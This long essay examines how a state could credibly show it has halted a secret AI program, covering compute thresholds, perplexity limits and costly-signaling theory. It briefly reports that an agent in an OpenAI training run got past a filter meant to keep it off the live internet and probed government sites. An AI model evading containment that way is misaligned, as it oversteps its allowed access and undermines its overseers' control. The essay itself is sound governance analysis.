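| None | 10²⁷ | 290 days | 10²⁷ | 290 days |
| 6 months | 5.8 × 10²⁶ | 167 days | 1.3 × 10²⁶ | 37 days |
| 1 year | 3.3 × 10²⁶ | 96 days | 1.7 × 10²⁵ | 5 days |
| 2 years | 1.1 × 10²⁶ | 32 days | 2.8 × 10²³ | 2 hours |

Nobody knows whether progress as fast as in the sixtyfold columns could last two years, and a halt that idled most chips would also slow the experiments that lead to better algorithms. But even at the slow rate, the time the rival has to find the cluster shrinks by two-thirds within a year. The rival may also not know which rate applies, because a secret program would hide its best methods. Barnett concludes that a halt meant to last more than a few months would probably have to restrict some AI research as well.

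### Reinforcement learning on existing models

In pretraining, the first stage of training, a model learns to predict text from an enormous collection of documents. A threshold that covers only this stage misses the reinforcement learning that follows. Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, warned that governments were writing laws on the assumption that bigger pretraining runs produce more capable AI, just as companies were turning to other methods.

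Later figures support the warning. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 were about equally good at predicting text after pretraining, but they scored 127 and 149 on an index of capability. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, attributes much of the gain to reinforcement learning. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the best score on its capability index began rising 90% faster in April 2024, roughly when the leading companies began to concentrate on reinforcement learning. The timing is consistent with reinforcement learning having caused the acceleration, but doesn't prove it.

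Stopping reinforcement learning would leave existing models usable but roughly unchanged. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) explains that models learn to be honest and harmless at this stage, as well as to write code, so stopping it would also prevent some repairs. A state might therefore want an exception for safety training, and would then have to persuade its rival that the training did nothing else.

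A breach through reinforcement learning would be even harder to notice than a pretraining run, because much of the computation is ordinary inference. A partial remedy is to count every operation spent on training a model since its training began, including those used to generate its attempts at tasks. Reinforcement learning then counts toward the same limit as pretraining, although the rival still has to detect it.

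### AI systems doing AI research

A state could stop all training and still use its finished models to develop better algorithms. Barnett warns that a model able to automate AI research could drive rapid progress through inference alone. Banning this use of models would keep the compute threshold effective for longer without restricting other uses of AI.

A ban on running models would be very hard to enforce. If a model runs on eight chips, a thousand chips can run 125 copies of it using only about 1.3 megawatts, and the whole hidden cluster of 100,000 chips can run 12,500. The output might be a few pages of mathematics or code.

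The ban is also difficult to word. Programmers commonly use AI to write software, including software that trains models, so a ban on all AI assistance would cover many of the staff at an ordinary data center. If the ban covered only "autonomous" research, the state could evade it by putting one person in charge of a thousand agents. A more practical rule would ban AI systems from designing, running or judging experiments that aim to make AI generally more capable, even if a person approves the results.

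### Human research on algorithms

A ban on people's research would have the same aim. Chips could still run existing models. In Barnett's view, the ban would ideally apply only to work that raises general capabilities, but some useful work would also do that. For example, a method that makes a medical model cheaper to run may also make the next large model cheaper to train.

Barnett suggests tracking researchers and interviewing them regularly about their work. Fairly few people can advance the most capable systems, so a government might struggle to recruit many of them into a secret program without anyone noticing. This would work less well if the researchers already had clearances and had vanished from public view years earlier. Researchers could also move to a country that refused to cooperate. And a state that keeps inspectors out of military data centers would probably keep them out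 of a classified research group too, even if the group had really closed.

How much human researchers matter also depends on how much of the work AI can do. If AI systems can replace them, interviewing every researcher in the country would reveal little about how fast the algorithms were improving.

### New data centers

Construction is the easiest activity to see, since large building sites are visible from satellites. Stopping construction would limit how far a program could grow, but everything already built could keep running. The state's million chips could still complete a run of 10²⁷ operations every 29 days.

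Existing data centers could also gain computing power without a new building. If the state kept replacing old chips with the newest ones, the same halls with the same power supply could hold almost twice as much computing power after two years, at the yearly efficiency gain that Berg and Ho expect. A promise about buildings therefore also needs a promise that total computing power, measured in H100-equivalents, will not rise.

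Scher and Thiergart would rather track chips than search for secret data centers, because covert sites may be hard to detect and few factories make the chips. Counting chips also helps if a state spreads its training over many small sites.

### When a dangerous model already exists

All these promises concern work that would make AI more capable. If the program has already trained a model that its rival considers dangerous, stopping further work doesn't remove the danger.

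The state could offer to delete the model, but it could not show that it had deleted every copy. Training creates many copies, because developers run the model on many chips at once and save versions along the way. Barnett calls verifiable deletion an unsolved problem and points out that even tamper-proof logs of the whole process might not be enough, since the developer controls the hardware and could extract the weights by other means.

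The number of chips that matters also falls once a model has been trained. Barnett says that a leading model may take 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train but only a small cluster to run. In the invented case, the rival has to look for 100,000 hidden chips until the model exists. Afterwards, eight or sixteen might be enough to run it, and no estimate of national chip stocks is accurate to within so few chips.

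The state would then have to promise to limit inference, for example by using its chips to run only approved models or do only approved kinds of work. Barnett expects such limits to be much harder to enforce than limits on training, and recommends acting before anyone trains a dangerous model. That advice doesn't help a government that halts because it fears its latest model, which is one of the likelier reasons for halting.

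The declaration should therefore say what the program had produced by the time it stopped. Outsiders cannot infer this from public products. The training records that Anthropic published in December 2026 included three unreleased internal models, from August, September and November. According to 机器之心, the November model was well ahead of the company's best public model. A classified program could keep such a model hidden for much longer.

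### OpenAI's pauses in 2026

The closest thing to a declared AI halt so far came from a company, OpenAI. After a cyberattack on the AI startup Hugging Face that involved OpenAI's models, the company stopped running inference on its strongest models in research clusters for tasks where they could run code or use tools with internet access. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models "intended for deployment." When OpenAI described these steps on August 18 in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold, but smaller training runs and tests were continuing. As worded, the two-week pause did not cover models that OpenAI meant to keep for research.

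On September 20 an agent in a training run got past a filter meant to keep it off the live internet. OpenAI stopped that run, then extended the pause to other "training, evaluation, and inference with tool-use (defined broadly)" on its most capable models, according to IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026). The pause would last until the company had confirmed that the gap was closed and had run more simulated attacks on the system.

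This is a fairly good definition because it lists the activities and gives two conditions for ending the pause. But it is unclear which models count as the most capable, and whether "with tool-use" applies to training and evaluation or only to inference. The definition also left OpenAI free to train weaker models, work on algorithms and build data centers.

The timing would have worried a rival more. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* dates the pause from September 20 to October 1. Condon (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, places the decision to halt on September 25, so for the first few days the pause apparently covered only the run that had gone wrong. OpenAI announced on October 23 that it had resumed, according to KSL's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access*. In the three weeks between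 the restart and the announcement, the invented state's million chips could have performed more than 7 × 10²⁶ operations. OpenAI had no obligation to give notice sooner, and it judged for itself when its conditions were met. To convince its rivals, a state would need to announce any restart beforehand and let someone else confirm that it had met its conditions.

### A limit based on perplexity

On November 22, 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed limiting what models can do instead of how much computation they use. The yardstick would be perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. A model reads a passage it has never seen and, before each word or word fragment, assigns a probability to every possible continuation. If *p* is the probability it gave to the continuation that actually came next, then:

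perplexity = exp(−average of ln *p*)

A model that always gave the right continuation a probability of one in four would have a perplexity of 4. A lower perplexity is better. Researchers often use the logarithm of perplexity, which they call the pretraining loss.

Pachocki suggested that developers agree on limits based on perplexity and other measurements, and cross each one only after people's ability to understand and monitor AI reached a set milestone. OpenAI published the log-perplexity of 13 of its models on a fixed sample of its own code. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) found that the log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and has fallen by about 0.156 a year since, seven times as fast.

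A perplexity limit has a clear advantage over a compute threshold. If researchers discover a way to pretrain a model with less compute, the threshold gets weaker, but the perplexity limit doesn't, because a better model still has a lower perplexity.

A limit on perplexity can miss progress that comes from reinforcement learning. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that OpenAI's graph shows little difference in pretraining between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years later. A limit set just below GPT-4's perplexity in 2023 would have allowed most of the company's progress until late 2025.

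Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, estimated how capability varied with perplexity and release date across 19 reasoning models with public weights. Scores rose by 6.9 points a year among models with equal perplexity, and by 13.3 points a year among the best public-weight models overall. The first rate is 52% of the second, with a plausible range of 35% to 75%. If the same holds for the leading companies' models, a cap would at most halve the speed of progress. Ivanov is unsure that it does, especially since developers under a cap would put more effort into whatever the cap didn't cover.

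Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan, replied on December 4, publishing the company's own pretraining losses. Kaplan welcomed work on shared measures but saw three drawbacks in using loss as a limit. According to oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), loss misses gains from reinforcement learning, developers can shift the number by changing how they train or test a model, and a cap would push them toward more reinforcement learning, which could be more dangerous. Loss and capability rank two models differently in Kaplan's figures, where GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored 137 on capability to o3's 149. Anthropic prefers to combine several measures, including how well a model can evade monitoring and how much AI is speeding up AI research.

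Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) describe a simple way to cheat in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*. A model that never produces the letter Z gives some correct continuations a probability of zero, so its perplexity is infinite, but it could be extremely capable. Auditors would spot that trick, though they might need to read the training code and data to catch better ones. Larsen and colleagues also worry that developers would keep discovering better methods during the halt without using them, and could then catch up very quickly once it ended. They still favor a cap as one part of a larger agreement, provided that a reasonable third party enforces it, but Pachocki did not name one.

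A more basic obstacle for a secret program is that measuring a model's perplexity requires running it, and a rival can run only the models that the state hands over. A perplexity limit might work between companies that admit auditors, but it would do little to settle a suspicion about an undeclared site.

### A wording for the invented case

A checkable version of "we have stopped" might read like this for the state with a million declared chips:

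- Since January 1, no chip that the state owns, rents or controls has trained any model whose total training, counted from its beginning in 16-bit operations, exceeds 10²⁵. This limit falls by 9% a month.
- No person or AI system working for the state is doing research meant to make AI generally more capable or cheaper to train.
- The state has 1,000,000 H100-equivalents and will not add to them, either in new buildings or by replacing old chips with faster ones.
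- An annex lists every model above the limit that the program had trained by January 1, including unreleased ones, and the sites and purposes for which the state may still use each.
- The state will give 90 days' notice before resuming any of this work.

The numbers are illustrative. A monthly cut of 9% matches the lowest published estimate of algorithmic progress, so it would be too small if the higher estimates are right. Inspectors could count the chips and try to reconcile the training totals with the chip-hours. They would find it much harder to verify the promise about research, which the state could break with a few servers in a locked room. The promise is still worth writing down because, if a defector later described such a room, the state could not reply that it had agreed only to stop large training runs.

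## Choosing signals that a cheating state would not send

The state in the invented case could publish that declaration whether or not it had 100,000 hidden chips, and its rival knows this. If the rival believed every such statement, a cheating state would have good reason to make one, so the rival has to discount even honest ones. Game theorists call a statement cheap talk when making it requires no sacrifice. A precise declaration is still useful because it gives inspectors something to check, but the rival can't tell from the words alone whether the state is cheating.

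An action can show that a secret AI program has stopped if a cheating state would have had too much to lose by taking it. Political scientists call such an action a costly signal, and much of their theory about it comes from crises in which one state threatens another. A state that halts a program is making a promise rather than a threat, which makes the problem harder.

### When a signal separates honest states from cheats

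Suppose a state can make some gesture that costs *c*, and that its rival will trust it if it does. The gesture separates honest states from cheats only if:

value of the rival's trust to a cheat < *c* < value of the rival's trust to an honest state

In return for a halt, the rival might relax its export controls or slow its own program. If those concessions are worth $20 billion to an honest state but only $8 billion to a cheat, only the honest state would make a gesture costing $12 billion. Both would make a $5 billion gesture, and neither would make a $25 billion one. The concessions might be worth less to the cheat because it expects the rival to find its hidden site within months and withdraw them. If it doesn't expect that, they could easily be worth more to the cheat than to the honest state, and then there is no cost that only the honest state would pay.

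The same gesture can also hurt one kind of state more than the other. Slantchev (2014), in *National Security Strategy*, describes a crisis in which a challenger gains 10 if its opponent gives in and nothing if it never starts the dispute. A tough challenger, which would fight if it had to, loses 5 by escalating, while a weak one, which would back down, loses 11. If the opponent gives in, the tough challenger comes out 5 ahead and the weak one 1 behind. Since a weak challenger would lose even if its bluff worked, it never escalates, and the opponent can safely believe any challenger that does.

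If escalating takes only 7 from the weak challenger's payoff, a successful bluff still leaves it with 3, so it sometimes bluffs. The signal still helps, because in the version of the game where the opponent resists only some challenges, it resists 15% of them, compared with 50% when escalating takes nothing, and the risk of war falls by 70%. A state therefore shouldn't reject a signal just because a cheat might occasionally copy it.

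### Four ways to pay

In 1997 the political scientist James Fearon distinguished two kinds of costly signal. A state that sinks costs spends money it cannot recover, whatever it does later. A state that ties its hands arranges to face a penalty later if it breaks its word. Tying hands reduces the temptation to cheat, while sinking costs leaves it unchanged, so a rival can learn from sunk costs only through the state's willingness to pay them.

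Quek (2020), in *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*, pointed out that Fearon's distinction combines two questions: whether the state incurs the cost now or later, and whether the cost depends on what the state does afterward. Separating them gives four kinds of cost, each of which a state halting its program could use.

| | Same cost whatever the state does later | Cost depends on what the state does later |
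|---|---|---|
| **Pays now** | Sunk cost: cancelling chip orders and losing the deposit | Reducible cost: placing assets in escrow, to come back if the halt holds |
| **Pays later** | Installment cost: continuing to pay for idle capacity | Tying hands: accepting a penalty for resuming |

Suppose the state in the invented case has ordered another 200,000 chips, then cancels and loses a $1 billion deposit. The supplier can confirm this, but the state could place a new order next year, and a cheating state that had already hidden 100,000 chips might not need more.

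The state could take on an installment cost by continuing to pay for electricity it doesn't use. If half of its declared chips stood idle, their share of the power would be about 700 megawatts, and at an assumed $60 per megawatt-hour the state would waste roughly $370 million a year. This would be an odd way to reassure anyone, since the state could switch the capacity it was paying for back on. It could also quietly stop paying. Quek notes that some installment costs need a tying-hands arrangement behind them for this reason.

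An honest state loses nothing from a penalty for resuming, such as an agreement by trading partners to stop selling it chips. With escrow, it loses only the use of its assets for a while. Quek's example of a reducible cost is a government that builds bomb shelters during a crisis. The shelters are expensive now but would reduce the cost of a later war, so the government's threat to fight becomes more believable. A halting state needs the reverse, a cost that it recovers by staying stopped.

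*Decoding Intentions* (2023), a paper from CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, applies the four mechanisms to AI. Its examples of tying hands include votes in international bodies and public commitments to test models. It counts licensing requirements and test facilities as sunk costs, long-term verification and tools for accounting for AI chips in data centers as installment costs, and investment in interpretable models as a reducible cost. Some of these examples fit their categories loosely. A government can repeal a licensing requirement, for instance. Chip accounting is the most useful of them for proving a halt, mainly because it shows the rival where the chips are. The expense of the accounting adds only a little to its usefulness.

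CSET also warns that private companies lead much of AI development and may not share their government's aims. A government could announce a halt the same week one of its largest companies announces a new data center, and the rival would have to guess which to believe.

### Whether people believe costly signals

In real crises, it is hard to tell whether a costly signal worked because so much else is happening at the same time. *Are Costly Signals More Credible?* (Quek 2016) therefore tested sunk costs in two controlled experiments, one online and one in a laboratory with participants from MIT. Participants played a game for money in which some signalers were randomly given high resolve, meaning that they had more reason to carry out a threat. Signalers could attach a cost to their threat. In theory, only the resolved signalers should have paid it, and the receivers should have inferred that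 those who paid were resolved.

Signalers with high resolve were more likely to pay, roughly as the theory predicts, but receivers were equally likely to back down whether or not the signaler had paid. Even free threats deterred 51% of the receivers online and 56% in the laboratory. A state could therefore give up a lot for a gesture that ought to be convincing and find that its rival hardly notices.

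The costs in those experiments were low, at 2 on a scale from 0 to 10. In December 2017, Quek tested higher costs on 1,707 American adults. They read that Country X had threatened war unless Country Z left a disputed territory, and that X's signal had a cost of 0, 2 or 10. Each person saw only one kind of cost and rated how likely X was to carry out the threat, from 0 (very unlikely) to 6 (very likely).

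| Kind of cost | No cost | Low cost | High cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sunk | 3.42 | 2.99 | 4.27 |
| Tying hands | 4.45 | 4.18 | 4.91 |
| Installment | 4.00 | 3.85 | 4.35 |
| Reducible | 3.11 | 4.04 | 4.95 |

For three of the four kinds, signals with a low cost were no more credible than signals with no cost. Fearon had suggested that this could happen because a half-hearted signal may reveal that the sender was unwilling to bear the cost of a full one. Only reducible costs raised credibility at both the low and high levels. Threats with high installment costs were not clearly more credible than threats with no cost, perhaps because people discount future payments. Comparing one row with another would be a mistake, though, because the wording alone moved the answers by more than a point. With a cost of zero, all four messages meant the same thing, yet their averages ranged from 3.11 to 4.45.

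Ordinary Americans may also judge signals differently from leaders. *Tying Hands, Sinking Costs, and Leader Attributes* (Yarhi-Milo, Kertzer and Renshon, 2018) reports a survey experiment on members of Israel's parliament, in which sunk costs and tied hands both affected how resolved a state seemed. How credible a member found a signal depended more on their general views on foreign policy than on their military or political experience.

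All these experiments concerned threats. *Quick on the Draw*, a survey experiment on the American public, compared hostile gestures with friendly ones. People took it as real evidence of aggression when a state mobilized a small part of its army, but did not see it as conciliatory when a state removed even a large part. The Soviet government was similarly unconvinced when the United States destroyed its biological weapons.

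### Why a promise is harder to believe than a threat

There may be sound reasons for this skepticism as well as psychological ones. Yoder (2026) identifies three sound reasons in *Reassurance versus coercive bargaining*, and all of them apply to a halt.

Growing power makes a state's threats easier to believe, because the state will only become more willing to fight. But its good behavior now is weak evidence of what it will do later, because it has good reason to behave well until it is strong. A government with a secret training run under way would likewise want to look as cooperative as possible until the run had finished.

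Reassurance also tends to put honest states at a disadvantage. A state that threatens war by buying weapons at least gets weapons it would want in a war, whereas one that gives up AI development becomes more vulnerable to third countries that haven't, even if it never meant to harm anyone. Honest states therefore offer smaller gestures, which are easier for cheating states to copy.

The third problem is that the rival may not know why a state acted. Yoder's examples include Nazi Germany, which presented its expansion in the 1930s as an effort to reunite ethnic Germans. A state might halt its AI program because it fears its own models, but it might also have run short of electricity or reached a dead end in its research. A halt for either of those last two reasons could be real but temporary, ending, for example, when a new power station opened.

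### Kydd's small first step

Yoder leaves open the possibility of reassurance, and the political scientist Andrew Kydd is more optimistic. Using a well-known model, Kydd (2000) argued that trustworthy states can identify each other if they are more willing than untrustworthy ones to take risks for the sake of cooperation. He applied the idea to the end of the Cold War, when Mikhail Gorbachev withdrew Soviet forces from Afghanistan and eastern Europe.

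In *Signaling Under the Security Dilemma*, Yoder and Haynes (2020) tested a version of the dilemma in which two states each choose whether to cooperate or compete, see what the other did, and then choose again. A trustworthy state likes mutual cooperation best, while an untrustworthy one would rather exploit the other's cooperation.

| | Both cooperate | It exploits the other | Both compete | The other exploits it |
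|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trustworthy state | 2 | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| Untrustworthy state | 1 | 2 | 0 | −1 |

These are the payoffs in the second round; the first-round payoffs are *α* times as large. Let *t* be the probability that each state initially assigns to the other being trustworthy, and suppose *t* is below one half, so that neither would cooperate without further evidence.

An untrustworthy state that cooperates in the first round to win trust gives up *α*, whatever the other side does. In exchange it has a probability *t* of exploiting a trusting partner in the second round, which is worth 2. It won't bother if *α* is greater than 2*t*. A trustworthy state that cooperates gains *α* + 2 if the other is trustworthy too and loses *α* if it isn't. Putting these together, the first round separates the two kinds of state when:

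2*t* < *α* < 2*t* ÷ (1 − 2*t*)

If each state gives the other a one-in-three chance of being trustworthy, the first step has to be worth between 0.67 and 2 times as much as the second. If the chance is one in ten, the range is 0.2 to 0.25. So some first step always works, however little the states trust each other, but with very low trust they would have to choose its size with unrealistic precision.

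Yoder and Haynes had 321 people, nearly all of them undergraduates, play this game for money in a laboratory at Purdue University. As the model predicts, pairs of trustworthy players cooperated most often in the second round when the first-round stakes were intermediate. At the lowest stakes, trustworthy players sent fewer than 60% of the cooperative signals, so a signal was weak evidence that the sender was trustworthy. At the highest stakes they sent nearly 85%, but few players risked sending one. Initial distrust reduced cooperation more than the model predicts. When players had only a one-in-three chance of meeting a trustworthy partner, trustworthy pairs failed to cooperate 60 to 80% of the time, even at intermediate stakes.

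Two governments could try such a first step by each idling a fifth of their declared chips for three months. In Kydd's model, however, each side sees what the other did, whereas a state that was still training at a hidden site would appear to be cooperating. Small steps can build trust about declared sites, but they can build trust about undeclared ones only if the rival has some chance of finding them.

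### A cheat with more to gain

*Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) applies signaling theory to a related problem. It supposes that the United States is about to acquire AI powerful enough to give it a decisive strategic advantage, meaning that it could get its way in every area of power indefinitely. Other countries might start a war to prevent this, so the United States would want to show in advance that it would not use the advantage to threaten their survival.

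In their model, a state is either restrained or aggressive, and only the state itself knows which. It sends a signal, and its rival then decides whether to attack. If the rival holds back, the state acquires the advantage and chooses whether to exploit it. Suppose each side would lose 10 in a war, and exploiting the advantage would be worth 50 to an aggressive state and nothing to a restrained one. A restrained state would give up to 10 for its rival's trust, the loss it avoids by preventing a war. An aggressive state would give up to 60, because it would avoid the same loss and also gain 50 by exploiting its advantage.

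The separating condition then requires a cost above 60 and below 10, which is impossible. Any sunk cost high enough to deter the aggressive state would deter the restrained one first. Installment costs fail for the same reason, since the state bears them however it behaves.

A penalty that applies only if the state exploits its advantage is more promising. If the penalty is at least 50, even an aggressive state does better by not exploiting it. Both kinds of state would accept the penalty, so the rival would not learn which kind it faced, but it would no longer need to know. Reducible costs can work the same way, and they don't rely on voters or foreign governments to punish the state afterward.

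Patell and Guest think two problems weaken even these signals. If powerful AI transformed a country's economy and shifted power far enough in its favor, a penalty that looks enormous today could be trivial to that country, and nobody might be left who could enforce it. They also doubt that American voters would punish a leader for breaking a promise to an adversary if the United States gained from it.

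The other problem is that a state's intentions can change when new leaders arrive or when the old ones find themselves with far more power. If *p* is the probability that a restrained state turns aggressive, the rival will hold back only if:

*p* ≤ cost of war to the rival ÷ cost to the rival of being at the state's mercy

If these losses are 10 and 100, a chance of more than 10% would make the rival attack. The formula applies only if the new leaders would go ahead despite the penalty. If the penalty were larger than anything they could gain, it wouldn't matter who was in office, so the danger from changing leaders depends partly on the size of the penalty.

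Patell and Guest also consider what they call foreclosure guarantees, which would make it impossible for the state to exploit its advantage. One example is an AI system that refuses to help threaten another country, even if its operator asks. Developers can't yet make models refuse reliably, and the rival would still need to know that no other system existed.

They are less pessimistic about more realistic conditions, in which a rival may doubt that a decisive advantage is possible, that the United States will get one, or that it would use one. A signal then only has to reduce the rival's fear below the point where the rival would start a war, and perhaps only until the rival catches up.

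### From restraint to a halt

Patell and Guest analyze a promise about how a state will use powerful AI, while a halt is a promise not to build it, but their central point still applies. In the invented case, suppose again that the rival's trust is worth $20 billion to an honest state. A cheating state gets the same $20 billion, plus a secret lead over a rival that has slowed down. If that lead is worth $40 billion, the cheating state would pay up to $60 billion for trust, so seeing a state destroy $15 billion worth of declared chips should not reassure the rival.

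The cheat has to allow for the chance of discovery, however. Suppose that discovery would cost it the lead and another $60 billion in penalties and withdrawn benefits. If *d* is the probability that the rival finds the hidden cluster in time, cheating brings an expected gain, in billions, of:

(1 − *d*) × 40 − *d* × 60

This is positive if *d* is below 40%, and a cheat will then copy any gesture that an honest state could bear. Above 40%, a state expects to lose by cheating, so a calculating government would close its hidden site. A sunk cost makes little difference in either case. Better signals hurt a cheat because it is cheating. For example, releasing former staff from their secrecy agreements would reveal some of an honest state's secrets, but it could expose a cheat's hidden program.

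Other parts of the argument hold only if the state has an overwhelming advantage. A state that halts before gaining one still needs trade, allies and imported chips, so other countries can still punish it. An honest halt also prevents the shift in power that makes promises of restraint hard to believe. The gain from cheating is limited to what 100,000 chips can achieve before somebody finds them.

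In Patell and Guest's model, the rival must either trust the state or go to war. A rival that doubts an AI halt can instead restart its own AI program. That makes a mistake less disastrous, but it also makes leaving the arrangement easy, so the rival may do so at the first bad sign.

Yoder mentions that the rival could make signals more informative by taking some precautions against the state regardless of how it behaves, which would reduce the reward for pretending to be friendly. In the invented case, the rival could continue its own research at a reduced pace throughout the halt. If this cut the value of a secret lead from $40 billion to $20 billion, a 25% chance of discovery would be enough to make cheating unprofitable. However, an honest state might see the rival's precautions as unfriendly.

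This changes if a hidden cluster could produce a decisive advantage before anyone found it, perhaps by automating AI research. The prize would then be as large as Patell and Guest assume, and a state that won it could ignore the penalties. They point out that such an advantage may not be technically possible, but a rival that considers it even fairly likely will have little use for any of these signals unless they also help it find hidden chips.

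The problem of changing leaders carries over almost entirely, since a new government could reopen the program without having lied to anyone.

### Assets in escrow

In escrow, a third party holds something valuable and returns it only if the owner keeps a promise. Patell and Guest consider escrow one of the more promising signals, but they think the United States would be very unlikely to accept it today.

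Holding a state's assets as a guarantee raises three difficulties. If the state gets its assets back on a fixed date, it can wait until then and break its promise the next day. The right amount is also hard to set, because a sum large enough to matter may be politically impossible. And a state with powerful AI might take the assets back by force.

Their answer to the first difficulty is to use AI chips. The state would keep them in a country it had little control over and use them remotely. They could stay there indefinitely, and the host could seize or destroy them if the state broke its promise. This suits a halt fairly well, since the state wants to keep running its existing models. The state would also be less able to recover the chips by force than the one Patell and Guest have in mind. But it would have to trust the host not to spy on its work, and it would have to keep adding to the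 deposit as newer chips came out and the old ones lost value.

Someone would also have to decide when the state had broken its promise. Patell and Guest describe a precedent in the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran. Any participant could report a serious breach to the UN Security Council, and sanctions would return automatically unless the Council voted to keep them lifted. An automatic rule is hard for a powerful state to block, but an honest state could lose its chips over a false alarm.

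The size of the deposit depends on how likely the rival is to catch a cheat. Leaving other penalties aside, escrow deters cheating if:

*d* × value in escrow > (1 − *d*) × gain from cheating

If a state would gain $40 billion by cheating and has an 80% chance of being caught, a deposit of just over $10 billion is enough to deter it. That is about 400,000 of the state's million declared chips, assuming each is worth $25,000. If the chance of being caught is 50%, the deposit would have to exceed $40 billion, but all the declared chips together are worth only $25 billion. At 20%, it would have to exceed $160 billion, more than six times their total value.

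## Public promises and the price of breaking them

If the rival has only a 20% chance of catching a cheat, even all the chips the invented state owns would be too small a deposit. A public promise needs no deposit. The penalty for breaking it is an audience cost, the political damage a leader suffers at home or abroad. A government can make such a promise in an afternoon, so it may be the first thing a state tries when it halts its program.

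### From threats to promises

The idea comes from the study of international crises. Fearon (1994), in *Domestic Political Audiences and the Escalation of International Disputes*, modeled a crisis as a contest of endurance in which two leaders choose at every moment whether to attack, back down or escalate. A leader who backs down suffers a domestic penalty, called an audience cost, which grows as the public confrontation goes on. A leader who never meant to fight would want to back down early, while the penalty was small, so each side learns something about the other's willingness to fight from its refusal to back down. The leader with more to lose at home is less likely to back down, and Fearon expected this to favor democracies.

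One of Fearon's examples was President Kennedy's televised speech in 1962 announcing a blockade of Cuba. If Kennedy had then let Soviet ships through, the American public would have known. But if a leader publicly promised to stop a secret AI program and then restarted it, hardly anyone outside the program would notice.

### Making a halt costly to break

A leader could start with a speech that repeats the compute limit, date and notice period from the declaration. Voters who hear only "we have paused our most advanced work" may assume the pause is temporary, and would then not consider a restart dishonest.

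A law could bar the government from spending money on the halted work. Officials who paid for it anyway would be breaking the law as well as the leader's promise, and the law would still apply under the next leader unless the legislature repealed it. In 1984 the US Congress barred intelligence agencies from spending money to support the Contra rebels in Nicaragua. President Reagan's staff got around the ban, partly with profits from secret arms sales to Iran. The law did not stop the support, but it gave prosecutors something definite to investigate. After the arms sales and the diversion became public in November 1986, Reagan's approval rating fell from 67% to 46% in a New York Times/CBS News poll, though he served out his term.

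A treaty extends a state's public promise to foreign governments. It can also require a state to give notice before withdrawing, but a state that cheats in secret gives no warning. Leonid Brezhnev led the Soviet Union when it signed the Biological Weapons Convention, and he had been dead for nine years when Boris Yeltsin admitted that the country had broken it.

The leader could also set dates for reporting back, so that people know when to expect evidence that the halt is holding. If the leader promises to publish the state's chip count and training totals every January and July, even people who could never find a hidden data center will notice a missing report. A cheating government could publish false figures, but more officials would have to go along with them, and each report would add another lie that could be exposed.

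### The chance of getting caught

The penalty in Patell and Guest's model only had to match the gain from breaking the promise, because everyone could see whether the state kept its word. In a secret program, the state pays only if somebody finds out. If *d* is again the probability of that, a state that cheats expects to come out ahead by:

gain − *d* × penalty

The promise binds only if this is negative, which means that:

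*d* × penalty > gain from cheating

Suppose a state gains 100 by cheating and the penalty for being caught is 150. If the chance of detection is 50%, the expected penalty is 75, so cheating leaves the state 25 ahead on average. At 80%, the expected penalty is 120, so the state would lose 20 on average and does better to keep its promise. The gain and the expected penalty are equal when the chance of detection is two-thirds. Secrecy therefore weakens the promise by lowering the chance of detection, even if the leader's words and the voters' anger would be the same.

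A larger penalty can make up for poor detection, but only to a point. With a 10% chance of detection, the penalty would have to exceed 1,000, ten times the value of the prize, and it is hard to see how voters could punish a leader that severely.

This condition assumes that the state keeps its gain even if it is caught, for instance because the secret model is already finished. If detection comes early enough to stop the training run, the state loses the gain as well, and the threshold drops to 40%, as in the earlier example of a $40 billion lead. Between 40% and 67%, the promise holds only if detection comes that early.

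Detection creates an audience cost only if the state's voters hear about the violation and believe it. A rival that finds the hidden cluster might keep quiet to protect its sources, or voters might dismiss the accusation because a rival made it. Suppose the rival has an 80% chance of finding the cluster and, if it does, a 70% chance of convincing the voters. The combined chance is 56%, so the expected penalty falls to 84 and the promise fails.

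*Politicians, the Media, and Domestic Audience Costs* (Slantchev 2006) traces audience costs to what citizens can learn about a policy from opposition politicians and the press. Potter and Baum similarly argue that, besides elections, citizens need channels of communication that limit how much leaders can manipulate information. When a program is secret, an opposition politician who knows about it usually can't discuss it, and a journalist may have nobody to ask, so the value of *d* depends heavily on legislative oversight and whistleblowers.

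A leader who cheats may also leave office before anyone finds the site, and so escape the penalty. If half of the 80% chance of detection comes after the leader's term ends, the leader's expected penalty is only 60.

### What voters punish in experiments

Historical crises are a poor place to measure the penalty for breaking a public promise, because leaders choose when to make threats. *Domestic Audience Costs in International Relations* (Tomz, 2007) used survey experiments instead. Respondents read about a country invading its neighbor. In one version the US president stayed out, and in another the president threatened to send troops but didn't. The penalty for backing down grew with the level of escalation and was especially clear among politically active citizens.

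In Tomz's survey, making an empty threat reduced approval of the president by 16 percentage points, according to *Backing Out or Backing In?* (Levy, McKoy and colleagues, 2015), which later adapted the scenario. The paper adds that 72% of Tomz's respondents gave the president's inconsistency as their reason for disapproving.

That explanation may be too simple. Kertzer and Brutger (2016), in *Decomposing Audience Costs*, pointed out that a president who backs down has both made a threat and abandoned it, and voters might dislike either. Comparing that president with one who stayed out from the start measures the reaction to both at once. They separated the cost of making the threat (the belligerence cost) from the cost of abandoning it (the inconsistency cost), and found that the usual experiments may overstate how much people care about consistency.

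A leader who promises a halt has not threatened anyone, so the belligerence cost does not apply. But some voters would have opposed the halt from the start and might be pleased to learn that it had ended.

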